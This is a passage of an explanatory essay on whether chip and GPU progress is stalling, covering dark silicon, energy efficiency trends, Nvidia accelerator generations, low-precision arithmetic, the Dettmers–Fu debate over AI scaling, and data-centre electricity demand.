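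Muehlhauser (2013), in *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, interviewed the forecast's lead author for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Esmaeilzadeh warned that the industry might stop making smaller transistors because customers would gain too little to pay for them. People would then buy computers as they buy paper towels, only to replace used ones. He said the forecast held only without a breakthrough in manufacturing or chip design. He saw the most promise in specialised chips and in calculations that tolerate small errors, and his group was designing circuits that imitate neural networks.

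### Ordinary programs and AI since the forecast

The forecast was about right for ordinary programs. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, a desktop processor from 2024, has 16 cores, four times as many as the Intel chip in the study, and each is roughly three times as fast. A program that splits perfectly across the cores would run about 12 times as fast on it. By Amdahl's formula, the extra cores make a program that is 95% parallel about 2.6 times as fast, and the faster cores bring the total to about 8 times. This is close to the forecast of 7.9 partly by luck, since the speed per core is a rough figure and the newer chip has a higher power rating, 170 watts against 130.

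GPUs improved far more than forecast. Nvidia's largest GPUs of 2010 could perform about 1.5 trillion operations a second. Its H100, an AI accelerator from 2022, can perform nearly a thousand trillion using about three times the power. Both figures are peak rates, and the comparison favors the H100 because its figure is for 16-bit numbers and the older one is for 32-bit numbers. Even so, a gain of several hundred times is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 2.7 times.

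The difference arises mainly because training a neural network is much more like ray tracing, the study's exception, than like the 12 test programs. Designers also built specialised circuits, as Esmaeilzadeh had hoped. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) describes many such circuits as orders of magnitude more efficient than a general processor or a GPU. Each handles only one kind of job, so a chip can hold many of them and leave most switched off, which makes the dark area useful. But the same paper notes that memory uses about half of a processor chip's power, and better arithmetic circuits do not reduce that share.

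Chip makers also stopped treating the power budget as fixed. In 2007 Borkar called a chip that used almost 1,000 watts "unreasonable". Nvidia's B200, an AI accelerator announced in 2024, is rated at about 1,000 watts, though it has more than five times the area of the chip Borkar had in mind.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *More Options, Less Dark Silicon*, Rob Aitken of the chip designer Arm says that heat still makes it very hard to run every part of a chip at once. Nick Ni of AMD describes a different kind of dark silicon, or idle circuitry, in AI systems, where a neural network may use well under 40% of the available computing power because data arrives too slowly.

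### More cores at lower voltage

The sceptics' third premise is that adding cores must increase energy use. That would be true if every core ran at full speed, but a slower core can run at a lower voltage. Dynamic power, the power used to switch transistors, is proportional to the frequency times the square of the voltage. At 80% of the original voltage and frequency, a core uses 0.8³ ≈ 51% as much dynamic power. Two such cores use about as much as the original core and do 1.6 times the work.

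Borkar proposed a more drastic change, running cores at half the frequency and 70% of the voltage, which cuts each core's power to about a quarter.

| Design | Work per second | Dynamic power | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core at full speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two cores, 80% voltage and frequency | 1.6 | 1.02 | 0.64 |
| Four cores, 70% voltage, 50% frequency | 2 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

So parallel hardware can reduce the energy a calculation needs as well as the time it takes, which Brian's argument leaves out. In *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) used the same principle to answer the dark silicon forecasts, arguing that a chip performs better with more of its cores running slowly than with some at full speed and the rest off. AMD made this trade in a server processor it sold in 2024, which had 192 cores and a rating of 500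 watts, or 2.6 watts per core. The four-core Intel chip that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues used as their baseline had about 31 watts per core.

The trade has limits. In *Limits of Parallelism and Boosting in Dim Silicon* (2013), Pinckney, Dreslinski and colleagues used simulations to measure how much energy a chip could save by splitting a task among enough slow cores to finish it as quickly as one fast core.

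Leakage limits how far the voltage can usefully be lowered, because a task that takes longer on each core loses more energy to leakage. Near the threshold voltage, speed begins to fall exponentially, and the extra leakage soon outweighs the energy saved in switching. In the 32-nanometre process studied, the best voltage was about 0.3 volts, and the energy use of a perfectly parallel task, with no overhead for dividing the work, could fall by a factor of nearly six.

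Serial code reduces the saving, because slowing it down delays the whole task. With 15% serial code, energy use fell by only a factor of two. Running the serial part on one core at full voltage raised the factor to 3.3. Grochowski, Ronen and colleagues at Intel had proposed a similar approach, in which a chip uses more energy per instruction on serial code and less on parallel code. Cores also have to exchange data and compete for memory. With all these effects included, the typical saving was about fourfold, and no test program gained from more than 25 cores.

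AI training has less serial code than those programs and can use far more cores, but its chips still lose energy to leakage. Designers also cannot repeat the saving with every generation. A fourfold gain is two doublings, and Pinckney and colleagues found that the available gain shrank as transistors got smaller. Chips running near the threshold are also more sensitive to electrical noise and small manufacturing differences. Intel demonstrated a processor that ran at 0.4–0.5 volts without a heatsink but did not plan to sell it, according to AnandTech's *Rattner Shows off Near Threshold Voltage Intel Architecture CPU* (2011).

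### Operations per joule

In the long run, the third premise depends on how quickly energy efficiency improves. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) found in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that the number of computations per unit of electricity had doubled about every year and a half for more than six decades, a trend now known as Koomey's law.

Gains in energy efficiency had already slowed by then. In a 2016 article in Electronic Design, Sam Naffziger of AMD and Jonathan Koomey reported that efficiency at full output had doubled every 1.6 years until 2000 and about every 2.6 years after that. They found that the efficiency of laptops under typical use doubled faster, every 1.7 years, but much of this gain came from saving power while the machine was idle. That helps a laptop, which works at full output 1–2% of the time, but does little for an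 AI data centre that is busy day and night.

Supercomputers are a closer comparison. Koomey reports in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* that their efficiency doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the most efficient machine in late 2013 performed 4.5 billion operations per joule and the most efficient in 2023 performed 65.39 billion, which works out to a doubling about every 2.6 years.

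| Machines at full output | Doubling time | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|
| All computers, mid-1940s to 2000 | 1.6 years | 76-fold |
| All computers, after 2000 | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| Servers, 2009–2016 | 2.9 years | 11-fold |
| Supercomputers, 2009–2019 | 2.1 years | 27-fold |
| Most efficient supercomputer, 2013–2023 | 2.6 years | 14-fold |

The sceptics are therefore right that efficiency improves more slowly than it used to, and there are signs of a further slowdown. The 2025 analysis found little improvement in the latest supercomputer rankings it covered. Those rankings measure performance in 64-bit arithmetic, though, and AI chips mostly use much shorter numbers, so the rankings may miss gains that matter for AI. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the trend as flattening, with chips approaching a floor that it estimates at around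 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation for present transistor technology.

Energy efficiency that doubles every 2.6 years still improves by about 31% a year, so a given amount of computing needs less and less energy. Total energy use rises because developers add computing faster than efficiency improves. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 31%, the electricity those chips need nearly doubles every year. Whether AI developers' electricity needs grow quite this fast depends on how much faster their specialised chips are improving than other computers.

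## AI accelerators: have they stopped improving?

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, do many simple calculations in parallel. They have improved somewhat faster than other computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers rose 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, reported a slightly faster rate for the leading chips. At these rates, efficiency doubles every 2.1 to 2.4 years.

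In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argued that progress in AI accelerators was over, extending the stagnation argument from ordinary processors to the chips that AI depends on. He is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and much of his work is on running large models with numbers stored in fewer bits.

### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers starts with the resources needed to move data. Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to bring them from memory to the circuits that do the multiplying. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic much more efficient but help less with the movement, which he says takes resources in proportion to the square of the distance. A processor's caches, for example, all use the same kind of memory circuit, but the larger ones are slower because the signals have farther to travel. Designers have therefore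 given more and more of each chip's area to memory. Dettmers thinks that a company could easily build a chip capable of 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations a second), but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

Like the LessWrong sceptic of 2011, he argues that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. He reasons that physical resources interfere with each other when people concentrate them in one place, and that new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones.

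Dettmers applies this to GPUs, which he says "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". In his account, later gains came from features that designers could add only once:

- arithmetic on 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones
- tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single step
- high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips next to the processor
- a unit that moves data in the background while the chip calculates
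- 8-bit numbers, and then 4-bit numbers

He thinks this list is now complete. He concluded from his own research on number formats that any further change would only trade speed against memory use. He still expects better memory and cheaper ways to package several small chips as one, but no other important improvements.

Engineers can also improve the rack, the cabinet in which dozens of accelerators work together. Dettmers expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

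AI models improve by roughly equal steps each time developers multiply the computing that goes into them by the same factor. Dettmers argues that the cost of each step stayed roughly steady while GPUs were improving exponentially. Without better GPUs, each step costs several times as much as the last. He concluded that AI had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has risen only about 1.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth in training compute, and most of the rest came from higher spending.

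If chips had stopped improving and spending had kept growing at the same rate, training compute would still have grown about 3.5-fold a year. A halt in chip progress would therefore slow scaling much less abruptly than Dettmers suggests. It would matter more later, because spending cannot grow that fast for long.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers's essay in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu leads the team at the cloud company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), published a week after Dettmers's essay, summarises Fu's reply.

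Fu argues mainly that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. Recent training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often used only about 20% of their chips' peak computing power, and finished models often use less than 10% when answering users. He thinks that better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of this, and that training in 4-bit arithmetic would provide further gains.

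He also argues that the models people were using in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and that clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest GPUs had barely begun to contribute. A disappointing year for models would therefore be weak evidence about the hardware then arriving.

The 20% figure leaves room for a fivefold gain at most, and no real program reaches a chip's peak. A fivefold gain equals about four years of recent progress in chip performance per dollar and, like the features on Dettmers's list, can happen only once. The figure for answering users may even support Dettmers, since chips waiting for data from memory use little of their arithmetic capacity.

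Dettmers and Fu appeared together in January on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). On hardware they kept to their positions, with Dettmers stressing the time and energy needed to move data and Fu the performance that developers leave unused. But both took AI's usefulness and adoption to be what matters in practice. Both were also enthusiastic about AI agents. Fu said agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which he considers one of the hardest kinds of programming, and Dettmers warned that people who don't use agents will be left behind. If agents can write better kernels, they can recover some of the unused performance without new chips.

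AI was still improving in late 2026. The best scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The earlier of Dettmers's two deadlines has therefore passed without the halt he expected.

### Nvidia's chips since 2017

Nvidia's V100, from 2017, is a useful starting point for testing whether AI accelerators have stopped improving, because it already had 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory. Gains since then cannot come from introducing those features. The newest chip, Rubin, began shipping in quantity in the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

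The table gives energy efficiency in trillions of operations per joule, calculated from Nvidia's peak speeds and power ratings. Rubin's speeds and memory bandwidth also come from Nvidia, but its power range comes from another source. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes a setting of 1,800 watts for efficiency and one of 2,300 watts for speed. Rubin's lower efficiency figures are based on 2,300 watts. The higher ones are based on 1,800 watts and are probably too high, because they assume that the chip still reaches its peak speed at that setting.

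| Chip | Power (watts) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 300 | 0.42 | – | – | 0.9 |
| A100 (2020) | 400 | 0.78 | 1.6 | – | 2.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – | 3.4 |
| GB200 (2024) | 1,200 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| GB300 (2025) | 1,400 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800–2,300 | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 | 19.2 |

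(The A100 could also multiply 4-bit integers, but developers rarely used that mode.)

At 16-bit precision, efficiency rose fivefold between 2017 and 2024, or about 26% a year, and has not improved since. Dettmers's claim is well supported at this precision. But at the lowest precision each chip supports, efficiency rose about 36- to 47-fold in nine years.

Rubin can do 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, and the V100 could do 125 trillion 16-bit ones. That 280-fold increase has three parts:

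280 ≈ 7.7 (more power) × 4.2 (more 16-bit operations per joule) × 8.75 (shorter numbers).

Shorter number formats contributed the most to the gain in AI accelerator performance, but they can't get much shorter. Higher power use contributed nearly as much, but it raises electricity costs. Only about a quarter of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from doing the same arithmetic more efficiently.

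Published trends can hide this. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected data on 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025 for *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* They found that the 16-bit speed per watt of each year's best chip grew by 55% a year, twice the rate in the table up to 2024. But Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. Their trend therefore includes the roughly tenfold gain from switching to 16-bit arithmetic and adding tensor cores, two of the features Dettmers says designers could add only once.

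The flat 16-bit figures since 2024 are partly Nvidia's choice, though. Chu and colleagues explain that Rubin has 40% more processing units than the GB200 and a 25% faster clock. Its tensor cores also do twice as much work per cycle on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which makes it 3.5 times as fast with those formats (1.4 × 1.25 × 2). Nvidia didn't double the tensor cores' work for 16-bit numbers because it expects developers to move away from them, so 16-bit speed rose only 1.6-fold.

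Something similar had already happened to the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's 64-bit performance peaked in 2022 and then fell, while AMD's best chip of 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit work. Engineers could still build fast 64-bit circuits, but Nvidia had chosen to use the space on its chips for something else.

AMD's 2025 chip did 12% more 16-bit arithmetic than Nvidia's, but its power rating was 27% higher, so it is not a similar exception to the stall in 16-bit performance.

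Eight-bit arithmetic is probably the fairest test of recent progress, because Nvidia still invests in it and developers use it widely. Efficiency at 8 bits rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.4 between the H100 and Rubin, or about 28–36% a year. The next generation after the GB200 roughly doubled its efficiency at both 8 and 4 bits, and began shipping within a year of Dettmers writing that "we have essentially seen the last generation of significant GPU improvements".

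### How far numbers can shrink

Halving the number of bits used to store a number halves the memory it takes up and usually doubles the speed of the arithmetic, but it also reduces precision. A 16-bit format can represent about 65,000 different values. Nvidia's 4-bit format can represent only 15: zero, and the positive and negative versions of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

*Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can work with so few values. The chip stores numbers in blocks of 16, each with its own scale factor. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. A scale factor of 0.005 maps it to 6, the top of the range. Another number in the block, 0.011, becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2, so the chip treats it as 0.010. Each scale factor takes 8 bits, so each number takes about 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits in total.

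Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers often reduces accuracy only slightly. When engineers converted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 this way, its score fell from 85 to 84 on a knowledge test and from 81 to 80 on a science test, and rose from 89 to 91 on a mathematics competition. Developers have also begun to train models with 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek trained most of DeepSeek-V4's parameters in 4-bit form, and Nvidia trained a version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers.

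Some parts of a model tolerate 4-bit precision better than others. Attention, the step in which a model weighs how relevant each earlier word is, produces many values close to zero, and such a coarse format can't tell them apart without special treatment. Converting values to 4 bits also takes time, which can cancel some of the gain in speed.

Dettmers has good reason to say that progress from using shorter numbers is nearly exhausted. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Some video models already store their record of earlier frames in 2-bit form, so stored numbers may still get a little shorter, but doing arithmetic at 2 bits is much harder. Del Sozzo and colleagues also consider it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter. They criticise "Huang's law", a popular estimate of GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, for mixing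 precisions and giving a rate nearly double their own.

### What a dollar buys

Dettmers's claim about 2018 was about cost. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates what buyers have paid for each kind of accelerator since 2023. The next table uses its figures, adjusted for inflation, for every chip except the V100, which has an assumed launch price of roughly $10,000, or $13,000 in 2025 dollars. Epoch AI's data end in 2025, before Rubin went on sale.

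| Chip | Approximate price (2025 dollars) | 16-bit speed per dollar (H100 = 1) | Speed per dollar at the lowest precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 13,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 (16-bit) |
| A100 | 13,000 | 0.65 | 1.3 (8-bit) |
| H100 | 26,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 (8-bit) |
| GB200 | 37,000 | 1.8 | 7.0 (4-bit) |
| GB300 | 42,000 | 1.6 | 9.3 (4-bit) |

A dollar bought about seven times as much 16-bit computing in 2024 as in 2017. Performance per dollar therefore did not peak around 2018, even at fixed precision and despite much higher chip prices. But 16-bit speed per dollar fell slightly from the GB200 to the GB300, because Nvidia raised the price and improved only the 4-bit speed.

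Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar across all accelerators sold has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. If anything, progress seems to have sped up, since Epoch AI's older *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling every 2.5 years for GPUs in general and every 2.1 years for those used in machine learning.

Improvement has been uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, when most buyers were still getting H100s, and then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to the GB200 and GB300. Anyone who measured the trend in early 2024 could have concluded that improvement had ended.

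Shorter numbers account for less of the 49% than one might expect, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. The GB300 still gains from 4-bit numbers after this adjustment, because its 4-bit speed is more than twice its 8-bit speed, and it made up over half of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Counting the GB300 at its 16-bit speed reduces the overall gain between early 2023 and late 2025 from about 2.5-fold to about 2.1-fold.

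Prices also depend on profit margins. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times as much computing per dollar as the H100. This is partly because Google pays only what the chip costs to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Even if chip designs stopped improving, competition and manufacturing experience could still make computing cheaper for some years.

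### The memory bottleneck

Dettmers's point about moving data matters most when a model writes text. For each token, the chip must fetch every parameter the model is using from memory, then uses each one for only a multiplication and an addition. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm, notes that a chip serving only a few users does one or two operations for every byte it fetches, though its design allows for two or three hundred.

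The remedy is to serve many users at once, so that each parameter the chip fetches does work for all of them. The number of users needed to keep the arithmetic circuits fully busy follows from the table of chips. A V100 could fetch 0.45 trillion 16-bit parameters a second and do 125 trillion operations. Each parameter needs two operations per user, so the chip needed

125 / (2 × 0.45) ≈ 139 users.

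The same calculation gives about 295 for an H100 with 8-bit numbers and 456 for Rubin with 4-bit ones. The real requirement is higher because the chip must also fetch a separate record of each user's conversation.

Memory has therefore fallen behind arithmetic, but the gap is smaller when memory speed is measured in parameters instead of bytes. Wing reports that low-precision computing rose at least 56-fold from the A100 to Rubin, while memory bandwidth rose 11-fold. Shorter numbers speed up memory access as well as arithmetic, since a 4-bit parameter takes half as long to fetch as an 8-bit one. Rubin's memory delivers about 85 times as many parameters per second as the V100's, and its arithmetic is 280 times as fast, so the gap widened by a factor of just over three in nine years.

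The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth did not widen between the GB300 and Rubin, as 4-bit speed and bandwidth both rose about 2.4-fold. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia first announced a bandwidth of 13 terabytes a second for Rubin. It then raised the target to 22 to catch up with AMD, and asked memory makers for speeds well above the industry standard. The memory makers had trouble reaching the target, and Nvidia's specifications now list 19.2.

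Better memory and faster links between chips have measurably increased the work accelerators can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index, published in November 2026, that accounts for both in estimating how much work accelerators can do for AI agents. By this measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips sold, but that growth cancels out in their ratio, which shows that each unit of arithmetic capacity became nearly 1.8 times as useful. If Nvidia had been adding operations that memory could not support, the index would have grown more slowly than computing capacity.

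### Gains from whole racks

Nvidia says a rack of 72 Rubin chips produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a rack of 72 GB200s. The Rubin chips do only about twice as many 4-bit operations per joule. The rest of the claimed gain must come from memory, connections and software, and from the choice of test, which uses a single model and demands fast replies. Nvidia labels the figure as subject to change. Even a gain half as large would show that rack-level improvements had not run out when Dettmers wrote.

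The connections inside the rack show why they might. The GB200 rack links its chips with about 5,000 copper cables, which have been a source of failures. To double the speed of the links for Rubin without doubling the number of cables, Nvidia's engineers found a way to send signals in both directions along the same wire at once. A circuit at each end subtracts the outgoing signal from what arrives. A wire has only two directions, so this is another improvement that can be made only once. Chu and colleagues expect the links inside larger systems to use light eventually.

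Nvidia's next step is a larger rack called Kyber. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, reports rumours that Kyber has slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, but its chief executive did not address the rumours. A delay would slow progress from one rack to the next and put a major improvement after the date by which Dettmers expected such gains to end.

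### Two earlier forecasts

Dettmers had predicted an imminent end to progress before. In a forecast posted on LessWrong, he wrote that artificial general intelligence would be physically impossible with classical computers. The forecast dates from about 2020, since he mentions writing on the subject five years earlier and his first essay about it appeared in 2015.

He listed several limits. Nobody can build structures smaller than atoms, a given area can shed only so much heat, printing errors become more likely as features shrink, signals cannot travel faster than light, and larger on-chip memories are slower. He expected computing to reach all of these limits "within a couple of years", after which models would "not improve much further". He thought an improvement of two orders of magnitude was realistic, and that neural networks designed to spread better across many chips might add one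 or two more.

Chips did reach one limit of this kind. By 2024, Nvidia's GPUs were about as large as manufacturing equipment can print in one piece. Nvidia then joined two pieces into one processor, and its chips kept getting faster. From the A100 of 2020 to Rubin, speed rose 13-fold at 16 bits and 56-fold at the lowest precision in common use. Both gains are within Dettmers's two orders of magnitude, though they took much longer than a couple of years. He was also right that developers would turn to mixtures of experts, networks that use only some of their parameters for each token.

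Dettmers's conclusion about AI was wrong. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which is the top of the range he allowed for, and the models improved greatly over that time. He had expected large clusters to lose too much time to communication, but developers found ways to use far more chips at once.

The LessWrong writer Veedrac made the opposite case in late 2021, in *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*. Veedrac expected transistors to keep shrinking roughly in line with the industry's roadmap until 2028, and argued that AI could keep scaling after that if people were willing to pay for larger machines. Veedrac accepted that Moore's law would end, possibly soon, but argued that so many people had wrongly announced its end that any new announcement needed better evidence than the earlier ones had.

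Veedrac was right about scaling but underestimated how much Nvidia would improve energy efficiency. A commenter on the post gave a 65% chance that GPUs and similar chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. Veedrac thought this too optimistic, because even transistor density was not on course to rise tenfold by then, and efficiency improves more slowly than density.

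Rubin passed the tenfold mark in 2026, two years early. It does 20 to 25 times as many operations per joule with 4-bit numbers as the A100 did with 16-bit ones, and about 10 to 12 times as many as the A100 did with 8-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, it does only 2.2 to 2.8 times as many. The commenter had expected about a twofold gain from better manufacturing and a fivefold gain from circuits for low-precision arithmetic. The manufacturing estimate was nearly right, but the low-precision estimate was too low. Dettmers now has good reason to think that gains from low precision are running out.

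## Electricity and money for larger AI data centres

When chips improve slowly, developers can still increase the computation they use by buying more chips and running them for longer. AI companies have done both, and the main reply to the stagnation argument is that they can continue to do so, within the limits set by electricity and money.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Epoch AI split the growth in the training compute of leading AI models since 2018 into three parts. The last column gives each part's share of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

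| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Multiplied together, the three rates give growth of about 3.6-fold a year. Training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, and the figures differ mainly because Epoch AI does not have all three numbers for every model. Faster chips contributed the least of the three.

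Longer training runs will probably be the first source of growth in training compute to stop contributing. A run that takes too long loses out to one that starts later with better chips and methods, so Epoch AI considers runs of more than about nine months uneconomic. On current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027 (90% confidence interval: 2025 to 2029).

Once training runs can't get any longer, only more chips and better chips can add to training compute. Together they have increased it about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* compares this with the total computing power of the world's Nvidia chips, which grows 2.3-fold a year. Training compute can grow faster than this total only by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing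 power in 2025. Using all of it would give them three to five times as much, which is about one year's growth in training compute at the recent rate.

### Supercomputers and AI clusters

*Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, a 2021 essay by the writer Magnus Vinding, cites the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, as evidence that growth in computing power was slowing. The 500th machine on the list improved exponentially until 2010, and the fastest machine and the total for all 500 did so until about 2013. By 2021, all 500 machines together had less computing power than the old trend predicted for the fastest one alone.

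Growth in the list's total performance has slowed further since. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the total reached 19.57 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic in November 2026, 4.4% more than six months earlier. Only 27 machines were new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. The fastest machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, runs at 2.2 exaflops and draws 42 megawatts.

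The record for computing capacity at one AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024 the largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. By November 2026 two sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together had the equivalent of 2.1 million, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). The largest AI site can draw about 25 times as much power as LineShine.

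The organisers of the TOP500 attribute the lack of new machines to AI companies buying up the memory and other components that supercomputers need. That explains 2026 well, but not why the list began to slow around 2010, long before the AI boom. Vinding blamed the approaching end of Moore's law, and the failure of Dennard scaling makes some explanation of that kind likely. His evidence was sound for the machines on the list but a poor guide to AI, because companies were about to spend far more on computing than governments and universities ever had.

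Vinding acknowledged one exception to hardware stagnation, which was that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had grown exponentially from 2012 to 2018. He thought this growth had stopped after 2018 and that much of it had been unsustainable. He noted that DeepMind's losses had risen from $154 million in 2016 to $572 million in 2018.

This had some basis at the time. Epoch AI also finds that growth slowed once training runs passed about 10²² FLOP, possibly because larger runs required big dedicated clusters, though it is not confident of the reason. Two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, also used so much computing that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower after it.

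But the computing used for the largest training runs has kept growing. According to Epoch AI, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 50,000 times the level at which the slowdown began. The cost has not stopped this growth. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, about 70 times what DeepMind lost in 2018.

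### Whether better models need bigger clusters

Glenn Lockwood, who helped run Microsoft's largest training clusters before moving to the data company VAST, doubts that larger clusters are still worth building. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) writes that Microsoft built a huge machine to train GPT-4's successor, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The model cost 15 times as much per token as OpenAI's standard model, and OpenAI withdrew it within months. But OpenAI's first reasoning model, which Lockwood thinks it trained on a smaller and older machine, was a great success.

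Lockwood concludes that developers now get better models by being "smarter, not bigger". He attributes the giant sites still under construction mostly to sunk costs, since companies planned some of them when GPT-4 was new. The one use he sees for them is faster training. A run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000, for the same money and with far less strain on the engineers monitoring it.

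His evidence is partly indirect. OpenAI never disclosed which machine trained its reasoning model, and his data on current training methods come from about two dozen runs. But other figures also suggest that training runs have not grown as fast as the data centres. Grok 4 dates from July 2025. The largest run in Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* used a little over 100 megawatts, about 20 times as much as GPT-3 in 2020. The largest sites can now supply ten times as much as that run used.

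*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows that the final training run takes less than a quarter of what OpenAI and two Chinese developers spend on computing for research and development. Experiments use much of the rest, and answering users requires a growing amount of additional computing. Companies therefore still have reasons to buy more chips even if Lockwood is right about the size of a single run. If better methods have replaced larger runs as the main source of progress, a limit on electricity would slow AI less.

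### How much electricity AI uses

Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic, is the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average consumption of the city of San Diego. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and Abilene with 824. Cooling adds roughly 20–40% to these figures. They are estimates from satellite images, permits and similar evidence, and about four in five should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

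The record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Construction plans suggest a slower pace. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3,600 megawatts by then. Companies may still start larger sites in time to keep up that pace, but would have to build them quickly.

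Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of world demand, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3% of demand, and that the electricity used by AI-focused data centres will triple. In this scenario, Our World in Data notes, AI-focused data centres will use about as much electricity in 2030 as all other data centres combined. These figures imply that AI-focused data centres used roughly 160 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 0.5% of the world's electricity.

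The world as a whole can supply that much electricity. The IEA expects global demand to grow by more than 3.5% a year until 2030, adding about 1,100 terawatt-hours each year. Data centres account for less than a tenth of that increase.

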